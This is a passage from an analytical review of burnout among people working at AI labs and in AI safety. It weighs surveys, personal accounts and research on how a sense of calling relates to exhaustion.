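Neither model includes working hours, so the two surveys cannot show whether a good culture protects someone who works 80 hours a week. People in open, supportive teams may work fewer hours. Trinkenreich, Santos and Stol review earlier research on IT staff, which concentrated on demands such as overload and role ambiguity (uncertainty about one's responsibilities). Unclear goals could be a particular problem in AI research, where people often do not know whether an approach will work or when they have done enough.

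Thinking their work is important does not seem to be enough to keep developers in a job. Massoni, Ginani and colleagues surveyed 78 developers in Brazil who had quit (*Relating Voluntary Turnover with Job Characteristics, Satisfaction and Work Exhaustion*, 2019). On scales from 1 to 7, the developers rated the significance of their old work at 5.15 on average, but their control over it at only 3.75. Their exhaustion before leaving averaged 4.2. The study had no comparison group of developers who stayed, and people who have quit may remember a job as worse than it was.

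### Crunch in video games

Crunch at game studios, a period of heavy and often unpaid overtime before a deadline, is one of the closest parallels in software to a frontier lab's push before a release. The best-known account is a 2004 blog post by Erin Hoffman, whose partner worked at the publisher Electronic Arts. She described a team that worked from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. seven days a week, with an occasional Saturday evening off, averaging about 85 hours a week. The crunch had started at eight hours a day, six days a week, which managers presented as a way to avoid a worse crunch later.

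In 2015, Amanda Peticca-Harris, Johanna Weststar and Steve McKenna analysed Hoffman's post, a similar one about the studio Rockstar, and readers' comments on both. They argue that organising work as a series of projects creates extreme hours and makes it harder for workers to resist them. Posts by angry relatives are good evidence of how crunch develops, but they cannot show how many developers burn out.

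In 2017, Henrik Edholm and colleagues looked at crunch more broadly, using interviews with developers and the post-mortems that studios write after finishing a game. They identified four types of crunch, all of which raised stress. One of the four had only positive effects on the game and its schedule, which may help explain why studios keep doing it. Crunch was less pronounced at studios that regularly ranked features by priority. A team that has already agreed which features it can drop can cut those instead of working through the weekend.

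### What AI tools do to the workload

AI tools could relieve some of this pressure by doing part of the work. But at one American technology firm with 200 staff, employees who used AI filled the time they saved with more tasks, and more kinds of task, even when nobody made them use it. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the findings, which come from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied the firm for eight months and carried out 40 in-depth interviews.

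The tools made it easy to start something new, so some employees began writing prompts during natural breaks in the day. They also switched between tasks more often. As they saw each other getting more done, they felt pressure to keep up. The researchers warn that this could lead to burnout, but this is a prediction, and a study of one firm cannot show how common the pattern is.

Feng and colleagues asked about burnout in their survey of developers. Those who faced greater demands reported more burnout (0.40), while those with more control over their work and better training in AI reported less (−0.36). Among the demands, workload mattered more than pressure from management to use AI, and control mattered more than training. Developers who viewed AI favourably also reported less burnout (−0.25). Those at larger companies felt more pressure to use AI and had less control, but had better access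 to training. Burnout did not differ reliably by role, company size or experience.

In written comments, developers complained that they had to check colleagues' careless AI-generated code and that managers expected far more output than before. "Everything AI-related is suddenly a Priority-1 Emergency," one wrote. Coding tools have improved a great deal since the survey in 2025, so developers may now spend less time correcting AI-generated code, but managers could also expect even more output.

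Part of the link between demands and burnout comes from the questionnaire itself. One of its four burnout items is about whether workload is manageable, and workload is also one of the two components of demands. People with too much to do will therefore score higher on both, whether or not they are exhausted.

In an annual survey of technology workers by Lenny's Newsletter, the share with significant burnout rose from 44.7% to 55.7% in a year (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026, *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*). Although 82% said that AI made them measurably more productive, 51% feared having to do more for the same pay and 46% feared getting trapped at an unsustainable pace. Only 22% feared losing their job to AI.

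Manager quality was the strongest predictor of burnout in the survey, but burnout also varied with how people thought AI had affected them. About half said AI had amplified them, meaning they could do more work and do it better. The 5% who said it had diminished them reported much more burnout. Frontier lab staff may mostly belong to the amplified group, since they build the technology and know it well. If so, AI tools might damage their confidence less than other people's, but could still leave them with more to do.

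### Why these surveys cannot show cause

Almost all of these software surveys are cross-sectional, meaning each person reported their working conditions and burnout at the same time. Trinkenreich et al. and Feng et al. both say their results are associations and do not establish cause.

A single survey that finds more burnout among people with bad managers can't easily show why. The managers may be wearing people down, exhausted people may be judging their managers more harshly, or a failing project may be making managers short-tempered and staff tired. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because there is evidence that burned-out people go on to report more demands. Surveys of current staff also miss anyone who has already burned out and left.

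A self-selected sample adds a different problem, because people's decision to take part may depend on how they feel. Suppose 300 of 1,000 technology workers are burned out. If 20% of the burned-out workers and 10% of the others answer a survey, the results will show a burnout rate of 46%, when the true rate is 30%. If 30% of the burned-out workers and 10% of the others answer the next year's survey, the reported rate will rise to 56%, although the same 300 workers are burned out.

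Those invented figures produce almost the same rise that Segal and Rachitsky report. They assume a big change in who answers the survey, and there is no evidence of one, so some of the reported increase is probably real. But the survey cannot show how much, and its 55.7% is a poor estimate of burnout among all technology workers.

Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence of cause. Few researchers have followed software developers this way, but a Swedish team has followed doctoral students.

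### Doctoral students and postdocs

Many AI researchers were once doctoral students, and academic research has a similar mix of ambition, competition and uncertain results, usually for far less money. A 2017 survey of 3,659 doctoral students in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, by Katia Levecque and colleagues found that 32% were at risk of having or developing a common psychiatric disorder, especially depression. That was about 2.4 times the rate among highly educated people in the general population. Students had more symptoms when demands were high, when they had little control and when work conflicted with family life. Symptoms also varied with their supervisor's leadership style. Burnout in software firms is associated with very similar conditions.

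Emily Satinsky and colleagues reached somewhat lower estimates in 2021, when they pooled the available studies of doctoral students. They estimated that 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety. In a 2020 survey by the journal *Nature*, 51% of postdocs, who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate, said they had considered leaving research because of mental health concerns related to their work. That figure may be too high for ordinary times, because the respondents chose to take part and the survey took place during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

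The Swedish study avoids self-selection because it uses national prescription records. Sanna Bergvall and colleagues found that before starting their doctorates, students collected psychiatric medication about as often as similar people with master's degrees. Their use rose throughout the doctorate, and by the fifth year it was 40% higher than before they started. It then fell noticeably, around the time most students finish. Prescription records cover only people who seek treatment, and they do not measure burnout. But the timing strongly suggests that something about doctoral study harms mental health, and that doctorates do not simply attract people who are already unwell.

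These figures are a better baseline for AI researchers than figures for the general population. If a survey found symptoms of depression in a quarter of a lab's research staff, that would be worrying, but it would be close to the pooled rate for doctoral students. The survey alone would not show that working at a frontier lab or having a sense of mission adds to the risk.

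## How common burnout is among people working on AI and AI safety

No published study appears to measure burnout among frontier lab staff with a standard questionnaire. The closest is a small 2026 survey of people who work on AI risk and several other global problems. A regional survey also covered loneliness in AI safety careers, journalists have reported on strain at one government institute, and a few well-known researchers have written about their own health. Together, these sources are not enough to estimate a burnout rate for frontier labs or for AI safety.

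### A survey of people working on global problems

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the website Clearer Thinking, described the survey in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on problems such as pandemics and AI risk. His team surveyed people who work on existential risks (threats of human extinction or of a catastrophe on that scale), on AI and on animal welfare. Some respondents worked on building up effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway through. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

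The team gave respondents a list of psychological challenges and asked which of them they faced in their work. The median respondent chose six.

| Challenge | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for one's position) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
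| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said these challenges did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. But Greenberg said very few seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression or generalised anxiety disorder.

His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, was surprised that so many people had thought about leaving when so few appeared to be clinically depressed or anxious. Greenberg replied that those diagnoses describe particular patterns of symptoms, and that people can struggle a good deal without fitting them. That is plausible, and it also explains how 29% could report hopelessness or depression, since it takes much less to report low mood than to meet the criteria for a disorder. But the survey may have missed the people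 in the worst state, because severely depressed people are less likely to finish an optional questionnaire and may already have left the field.

The burnout figure comes from a very loose question. Greenberg said that 59% had "some experience with burnout", and that the word could mean anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. Respondents picked it from a list rather than answering detailed questions like those in the Maslach Burnout Inventory, so someone who had a few bad months three years ago could reasonably have picked it.

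If many respondents were thinking of past episodes, far fewer than 59% would be burned out at any one time. For example, if everyone in the 59% had one six-month episode during five years in the field, and these episodes were spread evenly across the five years, about 6% of respondents would be burned out on an average day (0.59 × 6/60). Longer or repeated episodes would raise that figure, perhaps by a lot. The 59% is therefore compatible with most people in the field being burned out today, or very few.

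The sample is also small. If 60 people had been picked at random, the 95% confidence interval around 59% would run from about 47% to 71%. With 110 people it would run from 50% to 68%.

The respondents were not a random sample, though, and self-selection probably inflated the results, as it may have done in the Lenny's Newsletter survey. The size of the effect depends on how many people saw the invitation and ignored it. If it reached 500 people and 80 replied, 47 of them reporting burnout, the true share could be anywhere from 9% (if none of the other 420 had experienced it) to 93% (if all of them had). Neither extreme is likely, but the responses alone are not enough to narrow the range.

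The headline results also combine several fields. If half the respondents worked on AI safety and half on other problems, an overall rate of 59% could mean 45% in AI safety and 73% elsewhere, or the reverse. Animal welfare workers may spend their days looking at footage of suffering, which is a different strain from testing a model to meet a release date. The survey probably includes very few engineers who make models more capable.

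The survey is more useful for showing which problems are most common than for showing how common each one is. People who took part because work was wearing them down would be more likely to report almost any problem, so self-selection should distort the ranking less than the percentages. Difficulty switching off was the most commonly reported problem, well ahead of loneliness or low mood. Greenberg considers it a real problem because it keeps stress high and makes it hard to relax. Burnout researchers call this a lack of psychological detachment, and it can affect someone working 45 hours a week as well as someone working 90. The ranking may still be somewhat distorted, because trouble switching off is easier to admit to than depression.

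### Whether the figures are unusual

Even accurate figures would need a baseline for comparison. After Greenberg published his results, people in and around AI safety argued online about whether their work is harder on mental health than other competitive careers.

Those who doubted that burnout in this field is special pointed to early-career academics. In the *Nature* survey of postdocs, 51% had considered leaving research over work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's survey. About a quarter of doctoral students have clinically significant symptoms of depression, close to the 29% who reported hopelessness or depression. The doubters argued that long hours, weak boundaries, perfectionism and competition for status could account for much of the strain, whatever people were working on. They added that people in AI safety have a motive to attribute their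 suffering to the importance of their work, because that explanation is flattering.

This comparison is rough, even though the numbers are similar. Greenberg's 45% includes people who had only thought about cutting back, so the share who had thought about leaving may be well below the postdocs' 51%. The anxiety figures, by contrast, may exaggerate the difference between the groups. "Anxiety or worry" affected 54% of his respondents, while 17% of doctoral students had clinically significant anxiety, but many people worry about their work without having clinically significant symptoms. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same questions.

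Others objected that academia has well-known problems, including poor pay, little job security, and more people with doctorates than available posts, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If AI safety staff struggle as much as academics despite not facing those pressures, something else must be contributing, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

This objection works only if people in AI safety have reasonably secure jobs, and many do not. One estimate for 2025 put the staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety at about 1,100 full-time equivalents. People who run training programmes in the field expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, plus about 300 fellowships in other kinds of work. A fellowship may last only 12 weeks, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. But if 2,250 people each spent 12 weeks on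 a full-time fellowship, there would be about 520 fellows at any given time, equal to nearly half of the staff estimate. The real proportion is probably smaller, because the staff estimate leaves out many people and some fellowships are part-time, but temporary work is still clearly a large part of the field.

MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has more recently accepted 4% to 7%. Getting in does not guarantee a job afterwards. When MATS followed up 18 fellows five months after they had finished an extended stay, six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to there being fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them. Eighteen people from one cohort are too few to establish a rate.

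Other figures suggest less churn. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine later-stage fellowships, only 21.5% had taken another such fellowship at some point. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni are still in AI safety, although that figure would include people living from grant to grant as well as those with permanent jobs.

The parallel with academia is weakest on pay, because some fellowships pay well. Job security may be worse than in academia, because a postdoc's contract usually runs for a year or more, while a fellow on a three-month programme has to start on her next application almost as soon as she arrives.

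On balance, the fellowship evidence seriously weakens the claim that AI safety lacks academia's ordinary stresses, at least for people early in their careers. It is much less relevant to senior researchers at established organisations, and it hardly applies to frontier lab employees with large salaries and share awards. It also doesn't show that the subject matter is harmless. Many academics think of their research as a calling, so similar rates of distress in the two fields could mean that a sense of purpose wears people down in both. Splitting Greenberg's responses by type of contract would help, because if people in permanent posts reported as much strain as people on short grants, job insecurity could not be the main cause.

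### Loneliness in Australia and New Zealand

A smaller survey suggests that people may feel isolated where jobs are scarce. It covered 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, of whom 17 worked in AI safety and 20 hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 14 had often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing a career in the field, and another 12 had sometimes felt that way. Most respondents (83%) had at least sometimes felt low confidence, self-doubt or fear of failure.

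The respondents also rated 15 obstacles from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A lack of well-paid local jobs ranked highest, with an average of 3.11, followed by a lack of mentors, at 3.03. Both were therefore moderate obstacles for the typical respondent. Burnout research would count the pay and mentoring as job resources if these people had the jobs.

More than half of the respondents did not have a job in the field, so this is partly a survey of job-seekers, and looking for work is lonely in most fields. The organiser, who is not a trained social scientist, asked about loneliness and self-doubt because both had come up repeatedly in 35 earlier interviews. Loneliness is also different from burnout, and a person can have either without the other. The survey is better evidence about researchers outside the large organisations than about people at labs in San Francisco or London, who have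 colleagues nearby.

### Strain at the AI Security Institute

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute have a steady employer, work extensively with frontier models and see directly what those models can do. Several had taken leave or received professional counselling because of psychological difficulties, according to a Financial Times report of 22 September relayed by 이 (2026) in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, an article in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*. Four people familiar with the matter linked this to intense rounds of testing before model releases. They also mentioned that the technology was spreading and improving faster than expected.

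Four sources who broadly agree are better evidence than one person's recollection, and taking leave is a more definite event than reporting burnout in a survey. Counselling is harder to interpret, because people may seek it for reasons unrelated to work, and more staff will use it if their employer makes it easy to get.

Turning "several" into a rate also requires knowing the time period and how many people were at risk. Five people on leave in a year would be 2% of a staff of 250, which might be unremarkable for demanding office work. If all five came from one testing team of 25, they would be 20% of that team, which would be a serious problem.

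The sources named workload and alarm about AI together, and the two are hard to separate in a workplace where the most alarming results tend to arrive in the busiest weeks. Timing could help distinguish them. Strain caused mainly by the testing rush should ease after a model's release and a few quiet weeks, while fear about where the technology is heading would probably persist, and might grow once people had time to think about what they had seen.

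### What individuals have said

First-person accounts describe how strain feels and what a person believes caused it, but they cannot be used to estimate how common it is. Researchers who are coping well seldom say so publicly, and news outlets mostly cover people who are already prominent.

The fullest account is *200Bn Weights of Responsibility* (Hill, 2024), an essay addressed to other AI researchers by Felix Hill, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He wrote that he was in a psychiatric hospital with acute psychosis when his mother died after a long illness in April 2023, and that stress had probably been an important factor in the psychosis. He then had severe anxiety and depression for about a year and a half before he began to feel better. He credited his employer with moral and therapeutic support throughout.

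Hill's essay is useful for its list of what he found stressful about the work, though he does not use the word "burnout" and it would be wrong to treat his illness as a case of it. He could not get away from AI even at a friend's birthday party, where guests queued up to ask him about it, or when watching television, where many of the adverts were about it. Small changes in a model's performance could move his employer's market value by billions of dollars, and graduate school had not prepared him for that. He compared working in the field to taking part in a war, though he admitted the parallel was "somewhat tenuous".

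Several of Hill's complaints concern lost control over scientific work. He thought the success of making models larger had left little room for a scientist's own ideas, and that testing those ideas properly would often mean retraining the largest models, which even the richest companies could not afford to do repeatedly. Companies had also become wary of publishing, because a minor trick might help a rival, so researchers often had no idea what would become of their work. Hill said this uncertainty caused him "immense stress". He thought even the money could make things worse if it came from forces outside a person's control and from changes that made them love the job less.

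Hill's list does not include fear that AI might destroy civilisation. He called AI research "a wonderful, fulfilling profession" and hoped it would help answer great questions in science and philosophy. He sounds more like someone with a strong calling whose job had moved away from it than someone worn down by the stakes. Other people's accounts might well differ.

Hieu Pham described himself as burned out when he announced in February 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI. He had previously worked at Elon Musk's xAI. Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnamese AI researcher Pham Hy Hieu leaves OpenAI citing burnout* (2026) quotes his statement: "All the mental health deteriorating that I used to scoff at is real". He also called it miserable, scary and dangerous, and said he would take a break from frontier labs and seek treatment in Vietnam. He described his time at the two companies as a once-in-a-lifetime experience.

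In earlier posts, he wrote that xAI had given him technical tasks before his official start date in 2024, including work on power fluctuations in its Colossus supercomputer. In 2025 he described developing the company's Grok-3 model as taking months and a great deal of staff time.

Earlier in the month he resigned, Pham had also written, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted the post alongside warnings from other researchers. The order of the two social media posts does not show that dread led to burnout. Pham did not say it did in the words that either outlet quotes, and a tired person may also find the future more frightening.

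Raj Dabre, a senior research scientist at Google Research Australia, publicly thanked Pham for his honesty. In a post quoted by NDTV, he wrote that people at the frontier are well paid but that the enormous pressure to perform, which Pham had also blamed, takes an "insane toll". Dabre did not say that he was burned out himself, but his reply suggests that Pham's description seemed accurate to at least one researcher at another company.

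In July 2026, Lilian Weng stepped down from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company she had co-founded, and gave health as her reason. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life. She named no diagnosis but mentioned "consistent stress and workload", according to The Next Web. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that she attributed the strain to being a co-founder and wanted a more focused position, and that The Information soon reported her return to OpenAI. Frequent illness under heavy stress is consistent with burnout and with many other things, and Weng did not call it burnout in these accounts. She described the strain of one role, and founding a company is hard in any industry. Hill had made a similar point in his essay, calling being a founder "a particularly lonely journey".

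Some press coverage groups Weng with two people whose cases are quite different. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, presents harm to workers' health as the latest consequence of the AI race and lists Fidji Simo of OpenAI and Greg Yang, a co-founder of xAI, beside her. Yang moved to an informal advisory role after a diagnosis of Lyme disease, an infection. Simo gave up her full-time job because of a chronic illness she had had for seven years, according to her statement quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*. She wrote that doctors, friends and colleagues had long urged her to slow down, so overwork may have contributed. But neither she nor Yang reported burnout, and counting every health-related departure as burnout would inflate the total with illnesses that people get in every line of work.

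The remaining accounts come from one person who publicly called himself burned out, two who described serious strain in their own words, and one who recognised the pressure. These accounts show that capable, well-paid people at leading companies have found the work damaging, but even ten more would not show whether 5% or 50% of their colleagues feel the same.

### What a usable study would need

A prevalence study would have to start with a list of everyone in the group, such as a lab's staff, the institute's testing teams or all the fellows on a programme in a given year. Researchers could then invite everyone or a random sample, and report how many replied. Posting a survey link where interested people will see it is much easier, but researchers can't then calculate a response rate.

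The survey list should include people on sick leave and anyone who left in the previous year. Otherwise a lab's measured burnout rate could fall because exhausted staff had left. An outside research team could contact former employees more easily than the employer could, and would be better placed to promise anonymity. Without anonymity, safety researchers who worry about their employer's decisions might not answer candidly.

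Researchers could use the full Maslach Burnout Inventory, which would take a few minutes, and a short depression questionnaire. Everyone should report on the same recent period. A survey in the last week before a model release would get very different results from one a month later. Surveying people once during a busy period and again during a calmer one would show whether they recover.

The same questionnaire should go to people outside AI. Software engineers at large technology companies would be a reasonable comparison for lab engineers, and postdocs for researchers on fellowships. A study would need about 350 people in each group, several times as many as answered Greenberg's survey, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between burnout rates of 30% and 40%. A small institute has fewer testers than that, so it would need answers from nearly all of them and could still detect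 only large differences.

AI labs and institutes could publish the share of working days they lose to mental ill health each year, along with their headcount. They could do this soon, because they already know how many days they lose to sickness, and a doctor's note often gives a broad reason. This would replace vague counts such as "several" with a figure that outsiders could compare with other employers' without relying on survey volunteers. Absence records would miss people who keep working while exhausted, and there may be many of them where staff believe the work cannot wait.

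## Whether a sense of calling protects against burnout or causes it

Research on callings in other jobs is the best guide to how a sense of mission affects people at frontier labs, because there are no burnout figures for the labs themselves. Psychologists have measured callings since 1997, using questionnaires with statements such as "My work makes the world a better place". Many people who believe that their work on AI matters for civilisation would probably score high. Workers with a strong calling generally report less burnout than their colleagues, but they also tend to work longer hours and have more trouble switching off. Most surveys cannot show whether the calling protected these workers or whether burnout had already weakened other people's sense of calling.

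### The average result

The largest summary of this research is *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023). It pooled 201 studies from 1997 to early 2018, covering 185,857 people, and calculated the average correlation between calling and each of eight outcomes.

| Outcome | Average correlation with calling |
|---|---|
| Finding work meaningful | 0.61 |
| Engagement and involvement in work | 0.49 |
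| Job satisfaction | 0.46 |
| Psychological well-being, such as a sense of purpose in life | 0.45 |
| Confidence about one's career | 0.38 |
| Subjective well-being, such as satisfaction with life | 0.28 |
| Time spent in the job or organisation | 0.04 |
| Strain | −0.23 |

Strain here includes burnout, exhaustion, depression, anxiety, poor sleep, physical symptoms and money worries, so −0.23 is not an estimate for burnout alone. It is also modest. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 43% of people with an above-average calling would have above-average strain, compared with 57% of those with a below-average calling. People with a calling seem to find much more meaning in their work but to have only a little less strain.

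Results also varied widely between studies. None of the 25 studies that measured strain found reliably more of it among people with a calling. Even so, Dobrow and colleagues calculate that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from −0.54 to 0.13. At a frontier lab, a calling might protect people well or go with slightly more strain.

Part of the variation could come from what people mean by a calling. Some researchers define it as work that a person is passionate about, enjoys and finds personally meaningful. Others define it as work that society needs and that a person feels obliged or destined to do. Mission motivation is closer to the second definition, although an engineer who loves the problem and believes in the mission would fit both.

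Job satisfaction correlated more strongly with callings based on fulfilment (0.47) than with those based on duty (0.38). Finding work meaningful correlated more strongly with callings based on duty (0.80, against 0.58 for fulfilment), but the duty figure comes from only two studies. The correlations with strain were −0.24 for duty and −0.19 for fulfilment, too close to tell apart. Callings based on duty do not look more dangerous than those based on fulfilment in these studies, though only five measured strain alongside a duty-based calling.

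The questionnaires do not separate the two kinds of calling cleanly either. In studies that used both types of scale, the scores correlated at 0.59. Dobrow and colleagues sorted the scales by the wording of their statements. They placed one scale that other researchers had built on the idea of duty in the fulfilment group, because it contained statements such as "I am definitely an animal person".

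An average correlation can also miss a benefit that turns into harm when a calling is very strong, because it measures how well a straight line fits. Dobrow and colleagues raise the possibility that a moderate calling makes work enjoyable while a very strong one makes it addictive. They also note that much of the evidence of harm comes from interview studies of unusual groups, such as animal shelter workers, and that a meta-analysis of numerical results has to leave those studies out. People who work 90 hours a week on a technology they expect to transform the world are also an unusual group.

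### Teachers, nurses and doctors

More recent studies have measured burnout itself in particular professions. *Teacher career calling reduces burnout* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 2,929 teachers in one Chinese city. *Job stressors and burnout among clinical nurses* (Jin, Zhou and Zhang, 2023) surveyed 709 nurses at eight Chinese hospitals. *Work meaning in medicine* (Kovaks, Lipshits-Braziler and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training) and medical students in Israel.

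| Group | People | Correlation between calling and burnout |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 2,929 | −0.65 |
| Nurses | 709 | −0.42 |
| Medical residents | 62 | −0.30 |
| Physicians | 54 | −0.10 |
| Medical students | 82 | 0.03 |

The figure for teachers is very high for a survey of this kind, and may partly come from the questions. One statement on the teachers' calling scale was "I am passionate about what I do", and burned-out teachers would find that hard to agree with, whatever caused their burnout. The nurses' burnout score has a similar problem because it included cynicism, which a strong calling can keep low no matter how tired the nurse is.

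The nurses also answered questions closer to exhaustion, such as whether they were often too tired after work to start anything else. Those with stronger callings reported less of this tiredness (−0.39), so overlapping questions cannot explain the whole result. But they also reported lighter demands at work, and the link with tiredness weakened to about −0.22 once Jin and colleagues adjusted for those demands. The adjustment is hard to interpret because nurses with a calling may have had easier posts, or they may have found the same posts less demanding.

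Among the Israeli doctors, calling was associated with less burnout only for the residents. Kovaks and colleagues suggest that a calling may protect people during the hardest stage of training, which would be encouraging for staff under pressure at AI labs. But the groups are small, and the difference between residents and physicians could easily be due to chance. Residents' answers to the three statements that measured calling were also inconsistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.51, when researchers usually want at least 0.70.

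The physicians with stronger callings thought much less often about leaving medicine (−0.47) but were barely less burned out. If the same is true of AI staff, a calling may keep burned-out people in their jobs without doing much to reduce their burnout.

### What zookeepers and clergy gave up

Zookeepers are the classic example of people who make sacrifices for a calling. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American zookeepers and found that they thought of a calling much as the Protestant reformers did, as the place in the world's work that a person's gifts destined them to fill. Zookeepers with a strong calling identified more closely with their occupation and found it more meaningful, but they also felt a moral duty to do it and gave up income, free time and comfort for it. *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* (BYU News) lists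 low pay and physically demanding, uncomfortable and sometimes dangerous work among the sacrifices.

Such a duty leaves people open to exploitation. A zookeeper who would feel guilty about leaving the animals may well accept poor pay and long hours. Dobrow and colleagues suggest that zookeepers with very strong callings may also hold themselves to an ideal nobody can reach. Falling short of it hurts, so some do whatever the work seems to require, and others become extremely critical of their employer.

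A zookeeper may sacrifice a great deal for the job without burning out. The comparison with AI also fits some people better than others. Lab engineers are paid far more than zookeepers, but they can give up just as much of their time. Safety researchers who depend on a series of short grants are a closer match, since they may accept insecurity as well as long hours for work that seems too important to leave.

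Research on clergy suggests how giving up time for a calling could lead to exhaustion. *It's tough hanging-up a call* (Clinton, Conway and Sturges, 2017) studied church ministers, whose workday has no obvious end. Ministers with more intense callings worked longer hours and had more trouble detaching from work in the evening. They then slept worse and had less energy the next morning. But a calling also directly increased their energy, so the same minister could gain energy from believing in the work and lose some of it by working late.

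In an earlier diary study of Church of England clergy, which Dobrow and colleagues describe, those who were able to act on their calling felt better because they found the work rewarding in itself. A study of older workers found that those with a calling felt happier at work, which enriched the rest of their lives, but were also more prone to workaholism, which brought the two into conflict.

Difficulty switching off was also the most common complaint in Greenberg's survey of people who work on AI and other global problems. That fits what happened to the ministers, but his respondents may have struggled to switch off for other reasons, such as insecure jobs.

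Dobrow and colleagues doubt that the results for ministers and older workers apply widely. Single studies can draw on unusual groups, and across all the studies they pooled, people with a calling reported less conflict between work and life. Their point is reasonable for the average worker but less reassuring for people at frontier labs, whose work can fill evenings and weekends much as a minister's can, and who may have a model training overnight.

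### Harmonious and obsessive passion

Two people can believe equally strongly in their work but relate to it differently. Someone with harmonious passion loves the work and freely chooses when to do it. Someone with obsessive passion also loves it but feels driven to do it, often because her self-esteem depends on it. The standard questionnaire measures harmonious passion partly by whether people still manage to control their passion, and obsessive passion partly by whether they are unable to imagine life without the activity.

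Choi, Permpongaree and colleagues (2020), in *The Double-Edged Sword of a Calling*, tested whether these two kinds of passion explain why callings can go with both healthy engagement and workaholism. They surveyed 398 American workers through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All worked at least 20 hours a week and had been with the same company for over a year.

Calling was strongly linked to harmonious passion (0.80), which was linked to engagement (0.43), for an indirect effect of 0.34. Calling was also strongly linked to obsessive passion (0.66), which was linked to workaholism (0.38), for an indirect effect of 0.25. In the researchers' first model, calling was also directly linked to engagement (0.34), but its direct link to workaholism was only 0.12 and could have been due to chance. In this sample, people with a calling were therefore at risk of workaholism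 mainly if their passion was obsessive.

In the raw data, calling and workaholism had a correlation of only 0.11, so people with strong callings were barely more workaholic than anyone else. One possible reason is that harmonious and obsessive passion usually occur together (their correlation was 0.61) and harmonious passion reduces workaholism. Choi and colleagues' estimate of that reduction was negative, as expected (−0.18), but too uncertain to count as a finding. The reported indirect effect of 0.25 also lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.18, so at least one of those figures is wrong or on a different scale.

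Zong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between career calling and presenteeism*, found a much stronger link between calling and workaholism among Chinese nurses, with a correlation of 0.41. They surveyed 218 nurses three times, two weeks apart, first about their calling, then about workaholism, and finally about going to work while ill. More workaholic nurses went to work ill more often, so calling had an indirect effect on working while ill, but it was small (0.07 on a five-point scale). The effect was larger among nurses who were hard on themselves about their failings (0.12) and practically zero among those who were kind to themselves.

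The nurses' workaholism questionnaire included a statement about an inner pressure to work. A person with a sense of duty might agree with that more readily than with the American questionnaire's statement about racing against the clock. Nurses also know that a patient may suffer if nobody covers their shift. An evaluator who believes that a dangerous model may be released the next day could be similarly reluctant to stay home with a fever.

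### Three ways a mission can act on exhaustion

A mission can affect exhaustion directly. People may find worthwhile work less draining, so someone with a mission might finish a 50-hour week with more energy than a colleague who did the same tasks. The ministers' extra energy is the best evidence for this, and the nurses' lower tiredness also fits.

A sense of calling can also change how people live. An engineer who believes in the mission may stay later, check a training run from bed and work through a holiday. Each of these leaves her less time to sleep or recover, even if she enjoys it.

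Finally, a mission can change how strongly job demands contribute to burnout. Jin and colleagues found that demands were linked to burnout among nurses with a weak calling (0.32) but not reliably among nurses with a strong one (0.09), so calling acted as a resource in the job demands-resources sense. However, the paper's main results table gives the interaction between demands and calling a positive sign, which would mean that demands affected nurses with a strong calling more. The sign may be an error, since several other results in the paper suggest that calling is protective, but this is weak evidence for an effect that would matter a great deal at an AI lab. A mission could also make demands harder to bear there, since a failed test is more upsetting to someone who thinks that lives depend on it.

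These effects can partly cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-point rise in a person's sense of mission raises her harmonious passion by 0.5 points and her obsessive passion by 0.3. Suppose also that each point of harmonious passion changes her exhaustion by −0.4, because she enjoys her days and can stop in the evening, while each point of obsessive passion changes it by +0.3, because she can't. The net effect is

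(0.5 × −0.4) + (0.3 × 0.3) = −0.20 + 0.09 = −0.11.

Her mission makes her slightly less exhausted. Now suppose that a colleague's equally strong mission raises his harmonious passion by only 0.2 and his obsessive passion by 0.6. For him the net effect is

(0.2 × −0.4) + (0.6 × 0.3) = −0.08 + 0.18 = +0.10.

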